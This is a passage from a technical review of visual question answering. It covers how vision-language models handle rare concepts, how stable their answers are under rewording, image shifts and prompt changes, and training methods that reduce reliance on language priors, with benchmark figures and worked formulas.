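Frequency is not the only cause. A rare snake, for example, may be hard to recognise partly because it resembles other snakes. Many birds also look alike, and the model scored 29 points lower on rare birds than on common ones (40.1% against 69.1% with the smaller collection). On foods, it did slightly better on rare ones than on common ones.

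### Finding better names and more pictures

Sometimes the rare thing is the word and not the object. "ATM" appears about ten times as often in LAION's captions as "cash machine", so a model may recognise the machine but not the less common name. Parashar and colleagues therefore replaced each name with its most frequent synonym. They also tried retrieval: for each concept, they collected up to 500 images from the training data whose captions contained any of its names, trained a small classifier on them, and added its scores to those of the original method. These are the averages over the nine datasets for the model trained on LAION-400M, in per cent:

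| Method | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Standard names | 65.7 | 52.5 |
| Most frequent synonym | 67.8 | 56.9 |
| Classifier trained on retrieved images | 72.5 | 56.0 |

Both methods improved average tail accuracy, but nearly half of the gain from synonyms came from one dataset of satellite pictures, whose tail has only two classes. Retrieval helped common concepts more than rare ones, so the difference between them grew from about 13 to 16.5 points. This is a limit of the method, which can only retrieve pictures that exist. For some kinds of farmland in the satellite dataset, LAION-400M contained at most one usable image.

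Collecting more balanced data from the web has the same problem. Parashar and colleagues looked at MetaCLIP, whose makers searched for 500,000 phrases and kept at most 20,000 images for each. More than half of the phrases yielded fewer than 50 images.

In *From Head to Tail*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2025) applied rebalancing to VLMs. They examined the 665,000 examples of images and conversations used in the last stage of training LLaVA 1.5, a 2023 model. They counted nouns, objects in the images, pairs of objects that appear together, and ways of asking a question. On average, the rarest 97% of these items occurred in about 14% of the examples.

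Their remedy removes some common examples and creates new rare ones. An item that occurs in N examples gets the value P = τ/N, where the threshold τ is 120 for nouns. If "banana" occurs in 1,200 examples, P is 0.1, so the word has a 10% chance of being selected in each of them. An example stays in the training set if enough of its items are selected. If "feijoa" occurs in 12 examples, P is 10, and an image generator makes two new versions of each picture. A language model then writes conversations for the new pictures. Removing common examples reduced the data to 581,000 examples, and adding rare ones restored it to 665,000.

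Song and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.28 points over eleven benchmarks. Much of that comes from SEED-Bench 2, where LLaVA 1.5's score rose from 48.7% to 57.4%. But in another comparison in the same paper, the unmodified model scores 57.2% on this benchmark, which would reduce the average improvement to about 1.5 points. On VQA v2, accuracy rose by 0.3 points.

The gain on rare concepts was also small. On science questions with images, accuracy on the rarest 20% of cases rose from 68.5% to 69.0%, and on the rarest 5% from 67.9% to 70.1%. Accuracy on common concepts rose from 74.6% to 78.6%. The rebalanced data made the model somewhat better in general, but there is little sign that it fixed the problem with rare concepts in particular. The rebalancing changed only the last stage of training, after the image encoder and language model had already learned from far larger collections.

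### What newer models can recognise

When Parashar and colleagues showed randomly chosen rare concepts to two chatbots, LLaVA 1.5 failed on all of them, while GPT-4V recognised some. Both models now have successors. The broadest recent test is *What Remains OOD?* (2026), which measured how well 37 VLMs recognise unusual concepts at two levels of difficulty. The best scores were 79.8% on the easier level and 59.6% on the harder one, and the worst were close to zero. Every model did worse on the harder level. But the benchmark used one model to decide which level was harder, so the difference between the levels doesn't measure how much rarity lowers scores.

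*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) comes closer to measuring frequency itself. VLMs recognised emotions more accurately when the words for them were more common in written language, and this held across several languages. This is a correlation, and emotions with common names may also be easier to see in a face.

*OODBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 86.72% on ordinary images but 58.92% on the harder of the benchmark's main out-of-distribution sets. An image can be unusual without showing a rare object, so this result does not measure failure on rare objects alone.

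Retrieval still looks useful for rare things. In *Think Before You Link* (2026), the task was to match a name in a text to the right entity, with a picture as an additional clue. A system that combined Wikipedia search with VLMs that can reason step by step got 63.9% right for the 5% of entities covered by the fewest Wikipedia language editions, against 47.6% for an earlier model, Pangea. The system used different models and also added retrieval, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of either. The task also differs from VQA because the text already provides a name to search for.

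There is much less evidence on rare answers to familiar questions. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OAD-Promoter*, tested newer language models on GQA-OOD, but as part of a system in which other models first describe the image in words. The system scored 48.93% with LLaVA 1.5 and 50.21% with GPT-4. LXMERT scored 54.6% overall in 2020, but it was trained on GQA, whereas the newer system was given only a few examples. A language model that reads captions also can't tell that a rose is blue if the caption just mentions a rose. Xu and colleagues report one score per model, without separating head answers from tail answers.

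No directly comparable scores on common (head) and rare (tail) answers appear to have been published for a current VLM, so it is unknown whether the gap that Kervadec and colleagues measured has narrowed. On GQA as a whole, LLaVA 1.5 scored 61.9% in the tests by Song and colleagues, only slightly above LXMERT's 59.6%, but these overall scores don't show how either model's errors divide between common and rare answers. GQA-OOD's test questions are a subset of GQA's, so anyone who has kept a model's answers to GQA could calculate its head and tail scores without running the model again.

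## Do models give the same answer when a question is reworded?

Answer classifiers and VLMs both change some of their answers when only the wording of the question changes. An answer classifier learns what questions mean from a few hundred thousand examples, so its training data may not include a particular phrase. VLMs are sensitive to wording even though their language models were trained on vastly more text, which should make unfamiliar phrases rare. How sensitive they are depends a lot on the model, the kind of rewording and how the changes are counted.

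### Four wordings of each question

Shah and colleagues released VQA-Rephrasings, the first dataset for measuring whether models give the same answer to reworded questions, in 2019. They took one question for each of the 40,504 images in VQA v2's validation set and asked people to write three new wordings of it. The writers saw the original question and its correct answer, which had to stay correct for the new wordings. In a second round, people compared each new wording with the original and rejected it if it was ungrammatical or could have a different answer. They rejected 1,320 of the 121,512 wordings, about 1%, and writers replaced these.

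Shah and colleagues also defined a consensus score, CS(k). It is the share of all subsets of k wordings in which the model answers every wording correctly. If a model is right on m of n wordings, then

CS(k) = C(m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose a model answers "green" to three of four wordings of a question about a green banana, and "yellow" to the fourth:

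| k | Subsets of k wordings | Subsets with only correct answers | CS(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reported score is the average over all questions. It depends on correctness as well as consistency, so a model that wrongly answers "yellow" to all four wordings is perfectly consistent but scores 0 for every k. A model that alternates between "green" and "light green" can score 1 without being consistent, because an answer counts as correct if at least one of the ten people who answered the original question gave it.

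MUTAN, an answer classifier from 2017, answered 56.68% of single wordings correctly and had a CS(4) of 32.76%. If its success on each wording had been independent of the others, its CS(4) would have been about 10% (0.5668⁴). If it had always got all four wordings right or all four wrong, its CS(4) would have been 56.68%. The actual score is about halfway between these, so the wording decided the outcome for many questions. MUTAN's ordinary VQA accuracy was 59.08% on the original questions and 46.87% on the new wordings. Pythia, a stronger model from 2018, had a CS(4) of 39.49%.

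### Early remedies

Shah and colleagues' own remedy was cycle consistency, which creates new wordings during training:

1. The VQA model answers the original question Q. Call its answer A′.
2. A second network generates a new question Q′ from the image and A′.
3. The VQA model answers Q′, and training pushes this answer, A″, towards the correct answer A to the original question.

The total loss has a term for each step:

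L = L_answer(A, A′) + L_question(Q, Q′) + 0.5 × L_answer(A, A″)

The second step is difficult because an answer contains much less information than a question. Thousands of questions could have the answer "yes", for example. The generator therefore also receives information about which parts of the image the VQA model used. It still produces many bad questions, so a filter keeps only those that the VQA model answers correctly or whose encoding is very similar to that of the original question. For UpDn, adding the third step without this filter reduced accuracy on VQA v2 from 65.38% to 60.84%. With the filter, accuracy was 65.53%.

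Cycle consistency raised CS(4) from 34.47% to 42.55% for UpDn, from 39.49% to 44.30% for Pythia and from 39.87% to 48.18% for BAN, another answer classifier. Accuracy on the new wordings rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 points. So the models got only slightly more wordings right, but when they got one right, they were more likely to get the other three right too.

Kant, Moudgil and colleagues (2020), in *Contrast and Classify*, used paraphrases from back-translation, which means translating a question into another language and back again. An ordinary loss treats a question and its paraphrase as unrelated examples, so they added a contrastive loss that links them. Leaving out a normalising factor, the loss for example i is

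L_i = −Σ_p α_ip log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_p) / τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k) / τ) ]

The vector z_i is what the model computes from the image and question together, and sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors. The index p runs over the examples in the batch with the same answer, and k over all the other examples. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls when examples with the same answer move closer together relative to the rest. The weight α_ip is 1 for most examples with the same answer but higher if p is a paraphrase of i, so the loss pulls paraphrases together most strongly. Kant and colleagues also filled the batches with examples that are easy to confuse, such as those with similar questions or the same image but different answers.

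Their transformer model had a CS(4) of 51.82% when trained without paraphrases. Adding paraphrases as ordinary training examples raised this to 52.36%, and the contrastive loss raised it to 53.99%. This total gain of 2.17 points is smaller than the 3.6-point lead the model had over BAN with cycle consistency even without paraphrases. One possible reason for that lead is that the model's question encoder had been pretrained on large amounts of text.

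### Which rewordings do the most harm?

A human rewording usually changes several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a model's error. Whitehead, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Lexical Perturbations for Consistent Visual Question Answering*, also complain that people tend to add filler and sometimes change the meaning. For their dataset, VQA P2, they instead changed one expression at a time in 36,175 questions, using substitution rules from large language databases. Some rules replace a word with a synonym ("refrigerator" with "fridge") and others replace a longer phrase ("participating in" with "taking part in").

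Rewording questions with synonyms lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, averaged over four answer classifiers, while rewording them with longer phrases lowered it by only 0.9 points. Whitehead and colleagues suggest that the phrases mostly affect connecting words, which a model can ignore, while a synonym may replace the name of the object the question is about.

VQA P2 also replaces words with their opposites, so that "Is the window open?" becomes "Is the window closed?" and the correct answer flips. Accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points on these questions. The drop may exaggerate the problem, since flipping the answer isn't always right. For example, if a building is of medium height, the answer is "no" both when the question asks if it is tall and when it asks if it is short.

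Modular networks break a question into steps, such as finding an object and describing it. Whitehead and colleagues then trained these networks to use the same steps for both versions of a question. For a network called XNM, the consensus score on VQA P2 pairs rose from 68.8% to 74.4%. On the human wordings in VQA-Rephrasings, it rose by only 0.4 points. The training used the same substitution rules as VQA P2, so the network seems to have learned much that was specific to those substitutions.

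Similar differences between rewordings appear in VLMs. Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *PARC*, tested 22 of them on multiple-choice questions, including LLaVA 1.5 and InternVL2, all of which now have successors. A language model rewrote each question in several ways. If the rewriting kept the meaning, the VLM had to give the same answer as before, and if it reversed the meaning, the VLM had to give a different one. To make datasets with different numbers of options comparable, Schmalfuss and colleagues rescaled the share of successes s using the share r expected from random guessing:

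- (s − r) / (1 − r) if s is at least r
- (s − r) / r if s is below r

A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. These are the averages over all models and datasets:

| Change to "Which animal has longer fur?" | Should the answer change? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction: "State which animal has longer fur." | no | 0.78 |
| Shorter: "Which fur is longer?" | no | 0.73 |
| Longer: "In the presented picture, which animal has longer fur?" | no | 0.63 |
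| Negation: "Which animal has not longer fur?" | yes | 0.35 |
| "Less" for "more": "Which animal has less long fur?" | yes | 0.24 |
| Opposite: "Which animal has shorter fur?" | yes | 0.09 |

Among the rewordings that keep the meaning, making the question longer did the most harm. For a two-option question, a score of 0.63 means that about 81% of answers stayed the same. If longer questions also hurt answer classifiers, the extra words people added may explain some of MUTAN's 12-point drop on VQA-Rephrasings.

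The models did much worse when the meaning changed. On one dataset with two options, the score for opposites was −0.34, so the models changed their answer only 33% of the time, although they should have changed it every time.

Models can respond differently even to very similar wordings. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compared eight ways of asking for an object's colour, such as "What color is the…?" and "What color is this…?". For three older VLMs, the outcome was the same with all eight wordings in 81.7% of cases on average. InternVL-26B was less stable, giving the answer that matched the image only 55–57% of the time when the question began with "Can you tell me" or "Describe", but more than 76% of the time with the other wordings.

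Fine-tuning on template questions can make a model more sensitive to rewording. In *Geo3DVQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about aerial images, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fine-tuned on template questions lost about 9 points when GPT-4 reworded them. It still scored higher on the reworded questions than the original model did on the unchanged templates, so it had learned more about the task than just the templates.

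### How many questions are affected?

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested harmless changes to the question and the image. They used five small open models (Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters, LLaVA 1.5, InternVL and Phi-3.5-Vision) and ran some tests on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their questions came from four benchmarks: NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two images that lead to different answers; TextVQA, about text in photographs; DocVQA, about documents; and SeedBench, which covers many skills.

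The language model Qwen3-8B reworded each question in ten ways and translated it into 11 other languages, with a request to answer in English. Each image was changed in 27 ways, which included shifting it sideways by up to 16 pixels (pixels pushed off one side reappear on the other), cropping or padding its edges, shrinking it by 10%, rotating it by 30 degrees and placing a short text on it.

Rosenfeld and colleagues measured stability by H, the entropy of the answers to all versions of a question. H is not normalised, unlike the entropy that Kervadec and colleagues used for GQA-OOD. If ten of eleven wordings get the answer "yes" and one gets "no", H is about 0.3 with natural logarithms. A sample (one image with one question) counts as stable only if H is exactly 0, which means that every version gets the same answer.

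These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench:

| Samples | Share of all samples (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 79 |
| Stable under rewording | 67 | 85 |
| Stable under image changes | 71 | 88 |
| Stable under translation | 61 | 87 |
| Stable under rewording and image changes | 55 | 89 |
| Stable under all three | 43 | 91 |

Rewording therefore changed the answer to about a third of the questions at least once, and 45% changed with either the wording or the image. Stable answers were also more often correct. Calculated from these numbers, accuracy was about 66% on samples whose answers changed with rewording, against 85% on the stable ones.

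Part of this difference is inevitable, because when rewording flips the answer to a yes/no question, one of the two answers must be wrong. Confidence also matters, since models tend to change answers they gave with low confidence. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that confidence explained all but about a quarter of the link between stability under rewording and stability under image changes.

Stability in small open models can help predict whether a larger model is right. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 82% of NaturalBench correctly. A simple classifier that used only the open models' stability selected a set of Gemini's answers that was 92% correct and included 40% of all its correct answers. Selecting answers by Gemini's own confidence captured only 21% of them at the same precision. Some questions are apparently hard for many models, although the open models agreed only weakly on which samples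 were stable.

The image changes show why the method of counting matters. Averaged over all 27 changes, only 7% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers on NaturalBench differed from the original answer, but 36% of the images had at least one different answer. (This implies that 64% were stable, while another part of the paper gives the 71% in the table above.) If every change had an independent 7% chance of altering the answer, the share of images affected at least once would be

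1 − 0.93²⁷ ≈ 86%

The real share is much lower because the changes are concentrated in some images. On average, an affected image got a different answer for about five of its 27 versions (0.07 × 27 / 0.36). For a user who asks one question about one image, the risk is closer to 7%. The 36% is the share of images whose answer can change if someone tries enough versions.

GPT-4o gave a different answer under at least one of the 27 changes for 93% of the images, almost entirely because of the added text. This text was less harmless than some other changes because it included orders such as "You must answer" followed by a particular reply, which GPT-4o may have read correctly and obeyed. Sideways shifts are a better test of stability. They affected 19% of images for GPT-4o and 17% for both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In one example, a shift of two pixels changed Qwen's answer to whether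 a picture contained two monarch butterflies. Shifts likely have this effect because they change which pixels fall into each patch, so the encoder produces different visual tokens. On SeedBench, counting questions were among the most sensitive to shifts.

Newer models still change their answers when an image is shifted, or padded and cropped. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that these edits changed Qwen3-VL-2B's answer at least once for about 16–17% of SeedBench images. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured a rate of 21% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same benchmark, but the two studies may not have used the same shifts, so the lower rate isn't clear evidence of progress.

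Wording also matters in a related task, where VLMs judge whether a robot has carried out an instruction. In one test from *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout switched their verdicts between failure and success for more than half of the robot's attempts when only the wording of the instruction changed. Models trained specifically for this task were much more stable.

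### Instructions and answer options

A benchmark question usually comes with an instruction such as "Answer with the option letter". In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) varied only the text around the questions. They tried 61 versions with ten VLMs on three multiple-choice benchmarks, and some models' accuracy differed by up to 15% between versions.

The choice of instruction can change which model looks better. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions from 30 academic subjects, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat GPT-4o by 58.3% to 53.5% with the simplest instruction. When scores were averaged over all 61 versions of the instruction, leaving out the highest and lowest tenth, GPT-4o was slightly ahead, at 57.8% to 57.0%. Both models are from 2024.

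Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that these two commercial models were more sensitive to instructions than the eight open ones. However, the 61 versions don't all mean the same thing. One is an instruction to act as a careless student who overlooks details, and it cut the commercial models' accuracy by about half. Another includes the statement that option A has a 25% chance of being correct. A model that does worse after being told to be careless is following its instructions, so its lower score isn't a failure to understand the question. The commercial models also did better when they could reason before answering and worse when they could reply only with a letter.

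The order and labels of the options matter too. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared the usual labels, A to D, with the same labels in reverse. The models chose each letter about as often as it was correct on easy questions, but on hard ones LLaVA 1.5 (the 13-billion-parameter version) tended to choose "A" wherever it appeared in the list. This is a different kind of prior, since it favours a letter regardless of what the option says.

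*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reordered the answer options in several tasks from BLINK, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Reversing the options raised one 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a jigsaw task by 9 points. In the pairs of models compared, reordering changed the size of the gap but not which model did better.

Accuracy can also stay the same while many answers change, for example if a rewording makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), rewording had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four systems that answer questions about tissue samples, but it changed 8–23% of their answers. A doctor asking about one patient could therefore get a different answer depending on how the question is worded.

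### Do machine-written rewordings keep the meaning?

If a rewording accidentally changes a question's meaning, a different answer may be correct, but the test wrongly counts it as a failure. Whitehead and colleagues found that back-translation often changes the meaning. To avoid this, Kant and colleagues kept only paraphrases with a sentence-encoder similarity to the original of at least 0.95. Their back-translated questions had an average similarity of 0.88. However, a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that the meaning is the same, because changing one small word can reverse a question without changing much else.

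Even a few mistakes can have a large effect when each question has many rewordings. Suppose that 4% of the ten wordings in Rosenfeld and colleagues' test changed the correct answer, and that these mistakes were spread randomly. The share of questions with at least one such wording would be

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%

which is about as large as the whole share of questions that were unstable under rewording. Qwen3-8B is a fairly small language model, so an error rate of a few per cent is not out of the question. On the other hand, moving a picture by a few pixels doesn't change the meaning of anything, and it still changed many answers. Bad paraphrases may therefore inflate the result for rewording, but they can't explain the instability as a whole.

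Later benchmarks check the rewordings in different ways. For *Geo3DVQA*, people looked at about 100 of GPT-4's rewordings. Even if they had found no mistakes, a sample this small couldn't rule out an error rate of up to about 3%. *PSF-Med* (2026), which has 92,856 pairs of original and reworded questions about chest X-rays, used a language model as the judge. A model can check every pair, but it may miss the same subtle changes in meaning as the model that wrote the rewordings.

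The effect of machine rewording can vary by model. In *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), questions reworded by GPT-4o lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by about 11% but raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's by 3%.

### Consistent answers without the image

A model that always answers from the language prior can be perfectly consistent, because most rewordings don't change its answer, and shifting the image doesn't either. Using the image gives a model more ways to be inconsistent, since a new wording may direct it to a different object or change how it classifies an unclear colour.

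*PSF-Med* found that medical models given only the text could have low rates of changed answers, while models that paid more attention to the diseased part of the X-ray were sometimes more sensitive to wording. A low rate is therefore hard to interpret on its own. According to *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), MedGemma-4B, Google's medical VLM, gave contradictory answers to only 0.16% of the question pairs in *PSF-Med*. The model may understand the questions very well, or it may often give the usual answer whatever the X-ray shows.

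LLaVA 1.5, the oldest model in Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests, was also the most stable under image changes. It gave at least one different answer for only 23% of images. It may have relied more on the question than the other models did. A simpler explanation is that it shrinks every image to 336 × 336 pixels, so a shift of a few pixels in a larger picture almost disappears.

Ignoring the image can explain only part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stability on NaturalBench. The benchmark pairs its images so that a model answering from the question alone is right at most half the time. Of Qwen's answers that stayed the same under rewording, 85% were correct. At most 30% of these stable answers could therefore have come from the question alone, even if all the others were correct (0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 100% = 85%).

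## How do training methods against language priors work?

From 2018 to about 2022, researchers developed many debiasing methods for answer classifiers. These methods change training or inference to reduce a model's reliance on the language prior. Researchers mostly tested them on VQA-CP v2, where the usual training answers are often wrong in the test set. For example, Liang, Hu and Zhu (2021) report in *LPF* that about 80% of the training questions about the colour of bananas have the answer "yellow", while Cadene and colleagues found that most of the test answers are "green".

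Yuan sorts the methods into those that strengthen the visual information, those that weaken the language prior, and those that add training data or change the training strategy. Many methods add a question-only branch, a small network that measures the strength of the prior during training by predicting the answer from the question alone. Most of these methods remove the branch before testing.

### Making the question less informative

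Agrawal and colleagues introduced a model called GVQA together with VQA-CP to reduce reliance on language priors. One part of GVQA recognised things in the image, and another worked out from the question what kind of answer was needed. GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, against 24.96% for SAN, the model it was based on. However, it needed several stages of training and was hard to combine with other models.

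Adversarial regularisation, which *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* introduced, works with any model that encodes the question separately. A question-only branch receives the vector that the question encoder produces and learns to predict the answer from it. The encoder learns to make this branch fail, while the VQA model as a whole still has to answer correctly. In symbols, the VQA model minimises and the branch maximises

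L_VQA − λ × L_Q

where L_VQA is the loss of the VQA model, L_Q is the loss of the branch, and λ sets the strength of the method. The branch maximises this expression by making its own loss small, and the encoder minimises it partly by making the branch's loss large.

If a training example shows a yellow banana and the branch gives "yellow" a probability of 90%, the branch's loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. Training updates the branch's parameters to reduce this loss, but reverses the sign of the gradient passed to the encoder, so the encoder's next vector for this question makes "yellow" harder to predict. If the branch's estimate falls to 50%, its loss rises to about 0.69, and the VQA model needs the image to determine the colour.

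If λ is too large, the encoder also removes useful information, such as the fact that "What colour" calls for a colour. SAN's accuracy began to fall once λ exceeded about 0.2. A second term makes the method more stable. It rewards the encoder for a large difference

H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

where H is the entropy of the predicted answers. If the question alone gives 90% "yellow" and 10% "green", and the image settles the matter at 99% to 1%, the difference is 0.33 − 0.06 = 0.27. If the question alone leaves the two colours equally likely, it is 0.69 − 0.06 = 0.63.

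SAN improved much more with both terms than with either alone. Its score on VQA-CP v2 rose from 24.96% to 27.24% with the first term, to 25.75% with the second and to 33.29% with both. The encoder's question vectors also held less information about the answer after regularisation. A question-only model could answer 24.84% of the training questions from SAN's ordinary vectors but only 13.85% from the regularised ones.

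UpDn gained only 1.4 points overall. Its accuracy rose by 23 points on yes/no questions but fell from 46.05% to 35.48% on questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers. The encoder may have removed too much information. Yuan reports that Grand and Belinkov found that models trained this way used conspicuous image features but ignored important words in the question.

### Giving the prior to another model

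Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, left the question encoder alone and used a separate bias model to represent the prior:

1. Train a bias model that predicts the answer without the image.
2. Train the main model on the combined prediction of both models, without changing the bias model.
3. Use only the main model in the test.

The simplest way to combine them is a product of experts. If p(a) is the main model's probability for answer a and b(a) is the bias model's, the combined probability is

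p̂(a) = p(a) × b(a) / Σ p(a′) × b(a′)

where the sum runs over all answers a′. Suppose the bias model gives "yellow" 0.9 and "green" 0.1, and the main model is undecided:

| | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Bias model | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Main model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Combined | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Loss if this is the correct answer | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Loss without the bias model | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The main model now learns mostly from examples that contradict the prior. With 90 yellow and 10 green bananas, ordinary training would give a model that starts out assigning both colours equal probability a total push of 45 towards "yellow" and only 5 towards "green", so it would learn the prior first. With the product, the two pushes cancel from the start in any part of the model that depends only on the question. Learning the prior therefore doesn't reduce the loss, and the main model can reduce it only by finding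 what distinguishes green bananas from yellow ones.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the bias model supplies the prior, P(answer | question), so the main model only has to learn how well the picture fits each answer.

The banana example simplifies two things. UpDn classifies each possible answer separately as right or wrong, so Clark and colleagues applied the product to each of these classifications. Their bias model received only the question type, such as "What colour is the", so its top answer was "white" whether the question was about a banana or a door.

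The product hardly helped, raising UpDn's accuracy from 39.18% to 39.93% on VQA-CP v2. The method assumes that, for a given correct answer, the bias is independent of everything else in the example. If the main model can predict when the bias model will be wrong, it can learn to cancel that model's prediction instead of solving the task. Clark and colleagues observed this in an artificial test with pairs of sentences and three possible labels. Where the bias was random, the main model should have given the label indicated by the bias a probability of one third, but gave it only 22.5%.

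Their learned-mixin method therefore lets the main model decide how far to trust the bias in each example:

p̂(a) ∝ p(a) × b(a)^g

The model computes the exponent g from the image and question. When g = 1, the result is the ordinary product, and when g = 0, the bias model has no effect. For "How many" questions, whose usual answer was "2", g was 5.61 for a picture of two animals but 0.17 for a picture of 17 birds. This method reached 48.69%.

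It also lets the main model set g close to 0 and learn the prior itself. A variant called learned-mixin +H discourages this by adding the entropy of the rescaled bias b(a)^g to the loss. For the banana question, that entropy is 0.69 at g = 0, 0.33 at g = 1 and 0.07 at g = 2, so a larger g lowers the penalty. This version reached 52.05%. VQA-CP has no validation set, so Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty on the test set, which they call an important caveat.

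### Masking and reweighting

RUBi, the method of Cadene and colleagues, trains the main model and the question-only branch at the same time. The branch produces a mask, which is a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, and the mask multiplies the main model's scores:

masked scores = f(v, q) ⊙ σ(n(q))

f(v, q) gives the main model's scores, and n(q) is the output of the branch. The sigmoid function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies each answer's score by its own mask value.

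In their example, the mask is 0.8 for "yellow" and lower for other colours. For a yellow banana, this raises the probability of "yellow" from 0.80 to 0.94 and lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06, so the main model learns less from that training example. For a green banana, the mask lowers the probability of "green" from 0.50 to 0.30 and raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20, so the main model has to change more to get the answer right.

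RUBi's question-only branch has its own classifier and loss, which help it learn the prior. This loss doesn't update the question encoder, because the main model shares that encoder and would otherwise pick up the prior too. Without this loss, UpDn with RUBi scored 39.47% on VQA-CP v2, no better than plain UpDn. With it, UpDn with RUBi scored 44.23%.

A simpler option is to choose training examples so that every answer to a question type is equally common. On Cadene and colleagues' own small model, this raised accuracy from 38.46% to 42.11%, while RUBi raised it to 47.11%.

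Liang and colleagues reduced the loss of predictable examples directly. In their method, LPF (language-prior feedback), a question-only branch gives the correct answer a probability α, and the main model's loss for that example gets the weight

(1 − α)^γ

If the branch has learned the 90% prior, γ = 1 gives each yellow banana a weight of 0.1 and each green one a weight of 0.9, so the 90 yellow bananas and the 10 green ones both have a total weight of 9. With γ = 5, the totals are 0.0009 for yellow and 5.9 for green, so the yellow bananas have almost no effect on training.

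The source of α makes a large difference. When Liang and colleagues took it from the answer frequencies for each question type, UpDn scored only 40.04%. Clark and colleagues got 40.06% with reweighting in a similar test. When α came from the question-only branch, with γ = 1, UpDn scored 51.57%. The branch reads the whole question and also changes during training, so it's not clear which of these helped.

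### Subtracting the prior from the answer

In *Counterfactual VQA*, Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) objected to discarding the question-only branch. A model can tell from a question about a banana's colour that the answer should be a colour and that bananas are usually yellow, but only the second is harmful. Their method, CF-VQA, keeps the branch and subtracts its effect at inference.

The model has one branch for the question, one for the image and one that combines both. Let S(q, v) be an answer's score when all three branches work normally. S(q, ∅) is its score when only the question branch works and the other two give every answer the same constant. This second case is the counterfactual in the name, since it represents how the model would have answered if it had read the question but not seen the image. S(∅, ∅) is the score without any input. Then

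- total effect = S(q, v) − S(∅, ∅)
- direct effect of the question = S(q, ∅) − S(∅, ∅)
- total effect − direct effect = S(q, v) − S(q, ∅)

The model gives the answer for which the last difference is largest. Niu and colleagues tried two ways of combining the branches, and the simpler one is S = ln σ(z_q + z_v + z_k), where the three numbers are the scores from the question, image and joint branches. Here is an example with invented scores for a photograph of a green banana, where the image branch gives 0 for both colours and the constant is also 0:

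| | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Question branch, z_q | 3 | 0 |
| Joint branch, z_k | 0 | 2 |
| S(q, v) | −0.05 | −0.13 |
| S(q, ∅) | −0.05 | −0.69 |
| Difference | 0.00 | 0.56 |

The ordinary score favours "yellow", but the image did nothing to support that answer, so the difference is zero and the model answers "green".

During training, the question branch, the image branch and the combined score each have their own loss. The model also learns the constant, which has to make the scores with and without the image similarly spread out so that neither dominates the subtraction. Niu and colleagues show that RUBi and learned-mixin are special cases of their framework, and report that it improved RUBi by 7.5% with one additional parameter. Contrastive decoding later applied a similar subtraction to VLMs.

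### Showing the model which regions matter

Another group of methods gives the model information about the image that ordinary training data lack. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used attention maps from an earlier experiment, in which people read a question and sharpened parts of a blurred picture until they could answer. The maps covered 40,554 image-question pairs, about 6% of the VQA dataset.

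HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) compares two measures of how important a region is. The human measure is

s = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

where E_in is the average value of the attention map inside the region and E_out is the average outside it. If these are 0.8 and 0.2 for the region with the banana, s is 0.8. The model's measure, α, is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers that describe the region. It indicates how much the score would change if those numbers changed.

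The two measures have different scales, so HINT compares only the order of the regions. For every pair that the model ranks differently from people, it adds the difference between the two α values to the loss:

L = Σ |α_r′ − α_r| + λ × L_VQA

Suppose people rank the banana above the fruit stand behind it, but the model's values are 0.1 for the banana and 0.4 for the stand. This pair adds 0.3 to the loss. It adds nothing once the banana has the higher value. The ordinary VQA loss stays in the formula, with λ = 10, so that the model still learns the correct answer.

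Selvaraju and colleagues also tried training the attention weights of UpDn to match the human maps. This model scored 39.37% on VQA-CP v2, slightly below plain UpDn. Attention only determines which regions reach the later layers, and these layers can still answer from the question without using them. HINT trains the gradients, which depend on the whole path from region to answer, so it also changes the later layers. It reached 46.73%.

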